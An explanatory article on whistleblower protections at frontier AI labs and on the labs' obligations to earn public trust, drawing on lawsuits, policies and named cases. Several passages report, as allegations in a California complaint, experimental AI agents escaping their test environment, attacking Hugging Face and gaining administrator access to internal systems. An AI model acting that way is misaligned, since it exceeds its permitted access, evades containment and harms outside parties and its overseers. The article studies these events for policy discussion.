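# Whistleblower protections and public-trust obligations at AI laboratories

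## What is whistleblowing, and why does it arise at AI laboratories?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually by a current or former employee, to someone who could act on it. Since 2024 it has become a regular source of conflict at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their employees have complained to managers, written to regulators and resigned publicly over matters ranging from the wording of a contract to the survival of humanity.

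Employers may retaliate against people who report wrongdoing by dismissing, demoting or blacklisting them, taking away pay or shares, or harming them in some other way because of the report. Much of the law on whistleblowing deals with these risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct or other wrongdoing. A report covered by these safeguards is called a protected disclosure. Existing laws tend to protect a report only if it concerns a topic the law recognises and the whistleblower follows the established way of reporting. An engineer who is right about a danger and reports it in good faith may therefore have no protection if the report fails either condition.

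### Where a report can go

A reporting channel is the person or body that receives a report. It can be someone inside the company, a public authority, or the press and public, and AI employees have tried all three.

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, says he raised his concerns inside the company. He sued xAI in a California court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly about the company's neglect of safety, above all in its chatbot Grok. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations. An internal report exposes no secrets and can reach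 the people best placed to fix the problem, though they may also be the people who caused it.

Some whistleblowers report to an authority, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or another public body. In July 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, about a complaint they had filed there. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to enforce its rules against contracts that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. The SEC had a rule that fitted the complaint, even though it regulates financial markets rather than AI. Other authorities have since sought reports. In September 2026 New York's attorney general,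 Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* treats the invitation as a warning to employers.

Jacob Coxon went public in September 2026. After three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies put beating their competitors ahead of safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. No hotline or regulator has that reach, but competitors and hostile governments can also read whatever a whistleblower publishes, and laws that protect public disclosures at all tend to attach stricter conditions to them.

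### Working at a frontier lab

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will. Under at-will employment, the American default, either side may end the job at any time, and the employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for none. Protection against retaliation is an exception to that power. When a lab dismisses someone who has raised concerns, the dispute is usually about the real reason for the dismissal.

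Much of the pay comes as equity, meaning shares or similar interests in the company. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* relays a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's stock-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee, averaged over roughly 4,000 people. In 2025 the company's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff, who shared about $117 million in salaries and $225 million in shares, according to company accounts reported in Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Stock therefore made up about two-thirds of their pay. Individual pay varies widely around these averages, and a leading researcher earns far more than someone in sales or marketing.

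Employees usually earn equity in stages, a process called vesting, and those who leave early ordinarily give up whatever has not vested. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. This suggests that equity can discourage employees from speaking out even when nobody threatens them, because those with large holdings lose money if a public warning lowers the company's value. Employees have also faced threats, and OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk.

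Contracts also restrict what staff may reveal. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from sharing confidential information, which at a frontier lab can include most of what they know about a model. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from current and former lab employees, objected that broad confidentiality terms stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

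Some of the people who know about a lab's risks are not its employees. Bommasani and colleagues note that contractors carry out part of the risk testing on prominent models. Labs sometimes give independent researchers access too. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let staff of two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of a serious security incident. A contractor may see as much as an employee does. The lab cannot fire a contractor as it would an employee, but it can decline to renew the contract or withdraw access. Bommasani and colleagues consider whether whistleblower protections should cover such people a central question in AI. Wider coverage would increase accountability, but it would also require companies to build reporting channels for people they do not employ.

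### What insiders can see

Insiders matter because much of the relevant evidence stays inside the laboratories. Hilton and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, and had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Some of those duties have grown since, but the laboratories still produce the information and mostly decide what to release.

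Test results are the clearest example. A lab tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, then publishes only what the law and its own policy require. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of openness in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against those risks. Staff know the results, and they also know how carefully the tests were done, which a reader of the results could hardly detect. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Charles Grassley (2024) cited Washington Post reporting that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself. He noted that several employees had described the process as "squeezed".

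Labs also run models that nobody outside can use. A company may experiment with a system, or use it for its own research, for months before release, and Transformer argued in December 2025 that many potentially catastrophic risks could arise in that period. An incident of roughly this kind followed in July 2026, when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit against OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that during experiments OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the safeguards it builds into its public models.

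Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so outsiders can sometimes see the harm. But they could not have seen that in the weeks before, according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Outsiders also can't see security lapses that stay inside a company's network, such as one Bonta describes in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

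OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch. Bonta's broadest charge is that it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has examined these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. Whoever is right, the employees who ran those tests could have compared the company's plans with its practice at the time, while the state had to send subpoenas afterwards.

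Insiders can also misjudge risks. A researcher on one team may not know that another team has already fixed a problem, and someone who has spent years worrying about a danger may be too quick to see it.

### Misconduct, lawful danger and disagreement

Journalists use "whistleblower" for almost anyone at a lab who objects to something. The word therefore covers reports of misconduct, warnings about dangers that involve no lawbreaking, and disagreements with company strategy, even though these call for different responses.

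A report of misconduct alleges that the company has broken the law or some other binding duty. The SEC complaint against OpenAI is an example, because the whistleblowers claimed that the company's contracts were illegal. An official can investigate such a claim and reach a finding, and most whistleblower laws are designed for claims of this kind.

Someone who warns about a lawful danger alleges that something could cause serious harm even though no rule forbids it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy, which may be reckless without violating any statute. Rushed testing is another example, if the law requires no particular tests. New legislation can change which dangers are lawful. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, puts transparency duties on the labs, so a lapse that once broke only a company's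 promise may now break the law.

Disagreement with strategy is about what the company should do. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 said that nearly 400 of its employees had signed a petition that July for an industry-wide slowdown in advanced AI development. The signers may be well informed and may well be right, but signing such a petition discloses no hidden fact that an investigator could confirm.

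Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Coxon is the best-known AI "whistleblower" of 2026, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He was warning of a danger and disagreeing with the company's strategy, but he did not allege misconduct. Kim's lawsuit, by contrast, ties a danger to a breach of law. His lawyers write that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They presumably chose this phrasing because a court is more likely to protect a complaint in that form.

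Companies and campaigners both have reasons to blur the categories. A company benefits if a whistleblower is seen as a disgruntled employee, and a campaigner for slower development gains authority from being called a whistleblower. The useful test is what the person claims to know and whether anyone could check it.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

The dangers in these warnings also differ in size. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm, but definitions differ on how much harm qualifies. OpenAI's definition, which Grassley quotes in a footnote, sets the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many individuals. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

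An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country could be catastrophic but not existential, because the country would recover. Coxon testified to the New York City Council in October 2026 that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI systems, which "could end in human extinction". He did not give odds for extinction itself.

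Public discussion often fails to distinguish between the two kinds of risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that at the same hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she did not know, and that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of something catastrophic would be equally unacceptable. In this exchange, neither of them specified whether "catastrophic" meant fifty deaths or the death of everyone.

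### Aviation, nuclear power and finance

Congress has written whistleblower protections for employees in some older industries. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, from June 2024, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn counted about 60 federal whistleblower laws, in fields from meat safety to tax evasion. An aviation act of 2000 protects employees of airlines and their contractors who report breaches of air safety rules. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report breaches of safety rules or refuse to take part in an unlawful practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added further protection and cash awards for people who report to the SEC.

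In 2024, no federal whistleblower law was written specifically for AI workers, so they had to rely on laws written for others. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, told TechTarget that an employee might have some protection for reporting that a company had lied to investors about the risks of its AI, but might have none for reporting the risks themselves. Kohn was more hopeful about state law. Courts in about 45 states, including California, recognise a public-policy exception to at-will employment, and he thought it should cover a valid concern about catastrophic harm even without proof that anyone had broken a law.

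Copying the aviation or nuclear whistleblower statute would solve only part of the problem, because frontier AI has far fewer safety rules. Aviation and nuclear power have extensive rules and specialist regulators to enforce them, so an airline mechanic who reports a dangerous repair is nearly always reporting a violation too. A statute that protected only reports of violations would not cover an engineer who reports that an AI lab skipped a test no law requires.

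## Why should AI laboratories have to earn the public's trust?

People who think an AI lab can wrong the public without breaking any law usually start by arguing that frontier labs impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, which leaked in September 2026 before its shares went on sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who find that unacceptable can refuse to buy the shares, but nobody can opt out of the risk itself, because a pandemic or cyberattack that AI made possible would also hit people who had never used an AI product.

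Outsiders also cannot check most of what the companies say about these risks. Many labs have published a safety framework, a written policy for keeping catastrophic risks at a level the company considers acceptable. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out such a framework know far more than anyone else about whether the company follows it. Even the board and senior managers may not know.

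Commercial pressure encourages labs to make optimistic claims. A lab that admits a serious flaw may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs. A lab that tests carefully gets little credit if customers cannot tell its tests from careless ones. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems.

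AI laboratories create risks, hold the evidence about them and profit when people read that evidence favourably. Their own assurances are therefore weak evidence, and trust in them should rest on evidence that outsiders can verify. This argument puts the burden of proof on the laboratories and does not depend on a particular estimate of the danger. It does not show that they must stop their work or get everyone's consent, which no industry could obtain.

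### Being trusted and being trustworthy

The public's trust in a company may not match how trustworthy the company is. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) adapts a definition of trust from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Under this definition, we trust people when we think it likely enough that they will act in ways that help us, or at least don't harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them. Trust in this sense is a belief about a company, while trustworthiness is a quality of the company itself. The paper cites an account that divides trustworthiness into benevolence, integrity and ability. A lab with kind founders may lack the skill to control its models, and a skilled lab may abandon its principles when they become expensive.

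Public trust in AI should match the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that people who cannot check claims about AI may blindly trust or reject it, and so use it too much or too little. They compare this with flying. Passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft manufacturer, though even these sometimes fail, rather than on the manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety.

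Opinion polls can measure how much people trust AI companies, but not whether the companies have earned that trust. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians about generative AI, in which 31% said they were worried and 17% pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. The survey answers describe feelings about the technology and don't show how much people trust the companies.

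### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 most large AI developers had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to accuse them of "ethics washing". Brundage and 58 co-authors, several of them then at OpenAI, proposed that developers make verifiable claims instead. They defined these as falsifiable statements that people can use evidence and argument to judge as more or less likely to be true. One of their examples is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor with the right access could test. Another, a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, is much harder to test because almost any conduct could be said to fit it.

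Their ten recommendations included outside audits, shared records of AI incidents, payments to people who find flaws, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. They also borrowed the assurance case from the nuclear and aviation industries. In an assurance case, the developer presents a claim about safety, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them, so that a regulator can challenge any of the three. None of the ten recommendations dealt with whistleblowers, but in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure as the main tools of a "trust but verify" policy.

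Companies and governments have since built part of this system. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a framework by May 2025. California, New York and the European Union then began to require them. In September 2026, California's governor signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a place inside the company with access to its systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

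Outside checks carry security risks. Homewood and colleagues recall that an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's stored data. A reviewer at a frontier lab might see secrets that a hostile state would want. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish between reviewing compliance, meaning whether a company follows its framework, and reviewing adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep people safe if followed. A lab whose framework required very little could pass every compliance review.

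### What binds a laboratory

No general rule of American law makes a frontier lab a fiduciary for the public. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does when managing money for a child. Company directors in the United States owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. When people say that a lab owes the public grounds for trust, they are mostly making an ethical and political claim. Courts will not enforce that claim, though conscience, concern for reputation and elections may lead labs to honor it.

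A lab that publishes a promise may take on a legal duty as well as a moral one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish a lab that broke a public commitment on safety. Vague promises are harder to enforce this way, and a company can avoid such action by announcing a change of policy.

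Some obligations come from how a company is set up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, which means that their charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Delaware's statute requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the stated purpose. The statute lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, so the affected people have no right to sue under it.

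OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has had the power to appoint the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, allowed the restructuring after obtaining safety commitments. They can sue the Foundation in cases where an ordinary citizen could not.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders' plan to cede control of the board to experts who stood to gain only a limited amount from the company's success. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), since April 2026 the Trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,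 *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that the Trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The new powers address some of that criticism, but they come from a company policy that Anthropic has revised several times.

Law has the most force, and it increasingly covers what the companies once only promised. SB 53, for instance, forbids certain misleading statements about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general in Florida and California have also gone to court over OpenAI's conduct. Florida is asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards.

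### Anthropic's pause commitment

The industry's best-known promise was Anthropic's commitment to stop if it could not proceed safely. Its 2023 policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

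Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. An executive also cited competition, telling TIME, as relayed by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are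 blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces hard commitments with public goals that the company calls nonbinding and promises to grade itself on. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though it said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

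Outsiders now get more documents from Anthropic than they did before, but they have lost a promise they could hold it to. If the company is right that nobody could tell when a model had crossed the threshold, the old promise was less clear than it looked. But promises of restraint matter most when competitors are moving fast, and Anthropic gave this one up partly because they were. It did so openly, and before reaching the higher levels at which the most demanding safeguards would have applied, so critics can't fairly accuse it of secretly breaking its word. They can still say that a promise offers the public little protection if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

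### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems. It must assign an internal team and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check that these controls work, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee everything and see that problems are fixed.

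On paper, the accord comes close to what Brundage and colleagues asked for in 2020, but its enforcement is weak. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies choose their own evaluators, decide whether to publish the findings and face no stated penalty for ignoring the accord, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. An unpublished audit may improve a company's conduct, but it gives the public no evidence. The four layers also include no protection for employees who report that a control has failed.

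The signatories described the accord differently. Amodei called it "a start". Elon Musk, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies marking only their own. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed the accord because it lets companies adapt their controls and pick auditors without a government licence. It also argued that if something went wrong, the audits would help a court separate recklessness from a true accident, which is a real advantage, though it would come after the harm.

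Companies have continued to make voluntary pledges since then. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland.

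### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has staked more of its reputation on safety than its competitors have, so it has more to lose from a charge of bad faith. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement on 18 November 2026 saying "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists among the signers the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

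The Center accused Anthropic of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it retreated from earlier commitments. As evidence, it cited that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and was increasingly using its model Claude to build Claude's successors, a process the company had warned about. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

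Amodei had answered similar charges in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic really was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by citing decisions in which the company had given something up. It had supported SB 53, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, filtered biological content aggressively and refused to sell to companies based in China. He added that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive behind any of these decisions.

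Both lists are largely accurate, which makes the dispute hard to settle. The signers judge whether the company's conduct matches its reputation, while Amodei points to sacrifices that a purely cynical company would probably have avoided. An outsider cannot tell from either list whether Anthropic is following its current safety policy.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

A lab might prove that it had kept every promise and still be running a risk that most voters would reject. The democratic objection is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable, however honestly the companies report the risks they take.

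The objection is right about who should decide, but governments cannot decide well without evidence that the companies hold. Governments have also been slow to use their authority. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, and Trump had dismissed warnings about the technology as a "hoax" earlier that month. Governments can be secretive too. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. That left citizens with little basis for trusting the government's judgement instead of the companies'.

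Companies also help decide how much power governments will have over them. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, objected that under the bill only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt a model, and would have to go to a single court in Washington and prove an imminent risk. Each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden many state laws on AI safety.

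Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted a strong national standard and would revise the wording to give states a larger role. He added that the draft left whistleblower laws to the states. thezvi reproduces and criticises his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Wiblin conceded that Anthropic had grounds to fear a hostile administration with wide discretion, but thought the answer was to let states keep the power to stop a lab, or at least to let their attorneys general petition the court.

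### Is talk of trust just marketing?

Other critics think the companies talk about danger and responsibility to sell themselves. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said that warnings about AI helped the companies shape the rules and appeal to investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI, which already helps to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic had dropped a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself when it changed its policy.

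The companies deny this. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. Trump's adviser David Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on his long experience of corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

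He may well be right, but sincerity is poor evidence of safety. A sincere executive can be mistaken, leave, or give in to investors, and a claim made for marketing reasons may turn out to be true. Khlaaf and Clark both co-wrote the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, whose approach makes the quarrel over motives less important. Outsiders do not need to know why a company made a claim if they can test it, but when they cannot, the suspicion of marketing is a good reason to demand evidence.

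### Why insiders matter to promises

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in several small ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to publish them. If it hadn't, hardly anyone except its staff could have known.

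Auditors can find such lapses too, but they depend on the people they interview and the files they receive. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but also warn that employees may censor themselves. An engineer who expects to be fired for speaking openly will probably give the auditor a guarded answer, and the audit will then overstate how well the company complies.

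Staff also have some power because the labs compete for a small number of skilled people. Wiblin argues that companies change course partly out of fear that their employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys and leave. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Outsiders cannot easily verify this judgement, but they could check an employee's report that the company had skipped a test its own policy required.

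## How does the possibility of existential risk change the case for protecting insiders?

The ordinary case for protecting whistleblowers is that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and fear of retaliation can keep them quiet (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). This case doesn't mention extinction, but people who think advanced AI could end humanity have built a more demanding argument on it.

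The argument from existential risk starts from the fact that some harms are irreversible. Much of the law on dangerous products works after the event. A company that injures people has to pay them, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. After human extinction there would be nobody to compensate and no court to order it, so somebody has to notice the danger in advance. Jacob Coxon made a similar point to the New York City Council in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, he said that breaking things and fixing them later works for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built.

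The first signs of danger may appear inside the company before any release, as they did with the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to OpenAI, the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A regulator who inspected only products on sale would not have examined that model.

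The dangerous act may also be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model, with a little prompting, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law, though a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. Courts often take years to settle how the law applies to new technology. The file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, and American courts were still deciding in 2005 whether its successors were legal.

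If all this is right, a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking will miss some of the most serious cases. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made this objection to ordinary whistleblower protections in 2024, saying that many of the risks it raised were "not yet regulated".

### Which premises need extinction

Most of this argument holds for any serious hidden danger. A lab could hide a fault that helps criminals empty bank accounts, and there might be no statute that covers it. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss.

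The gap in the law may also be temporary. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that ordinary protections would cover reports of illegal activity once regulations defined what was illegal. It still recommends extra protection and rewards, because AI may pose risks that regulators did not foresee.

Only the premise about irreversibility comes close to depending on the risk of extinction, and even irreversibility is a matter of degree. Money can't bring back the dead, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns, so the threat of lawsuits deters too little when a disaster is large enough. Extinction is the extreme case, in which compensation would be useless.

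### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the harm matters. Suppose a new law protects lab employees who report dangers. For each model release, let p be the chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, d the added chance that someone discovers the fault because of the law, m the chance that discovery averts the harm, and L the size of the loss. Let f be the number of extra false alarms the law produces, and c the cost of investigating each one. Protection pays if

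p × d × m × L > f × c

The numbers in this example are invented. If p is 0.01, d is 0.2, m is 0.5 and L is $1 billion, the expected gain is $1 million per release. Five false alarms at $100,000 each cost $500,000, so the law is worth having. If the law raised the chance of discovery by only 5 percentage points, the gain would fall to $250,000 and the law would not be worth having. People can use evidence to argue about these inputs. Companies can count their false alarms, and older industries have some experience with whether protection leads people to report.

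Now let L be the loss from human extinction, which is $80 quadrillion if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million. If d, m and the cost of false alarms stay the same, the law's expected gain exceeds that cost whenever the chance that a release carries a fatal fault is higher than about one in 16 billion. The expected gain is $8 million per release if the chance is one in a billion, but only $80,000, well below the cost of the false alarms, if it is one in a hundred billion. Nobody knows how to tell which of these two chances is right, and whether the law is worthwhile depends on it.

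The same method would justify almost any precaution, and even the opposite policy, since an opponent could suppose an equally tiny chance that a whistleblower causes the catastrophe by leaking the secrets of a dangerous model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such forecasts present speculation as measurement. They conceded that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty cannot show that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

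The case for protecting insiders is therefore sounder when it rests on hidden information, gaps in the law, and losses on a scale people have seen before. Extinction is a further reason to care about the result for people who consider it a real possibility.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

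According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon says he first took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to an AI safety job there, but decided that even safety work at the company "felt like being complicit in the race".

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about their practices (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that anyone could shut down. She still thought he had done some good, partly because a warning with so little detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

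One passage in the thread comes close to a disclosure. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. An investigator could check whether a company's leaders tell the public one thing and each other another, but Coxon gave no names, dates or messages.

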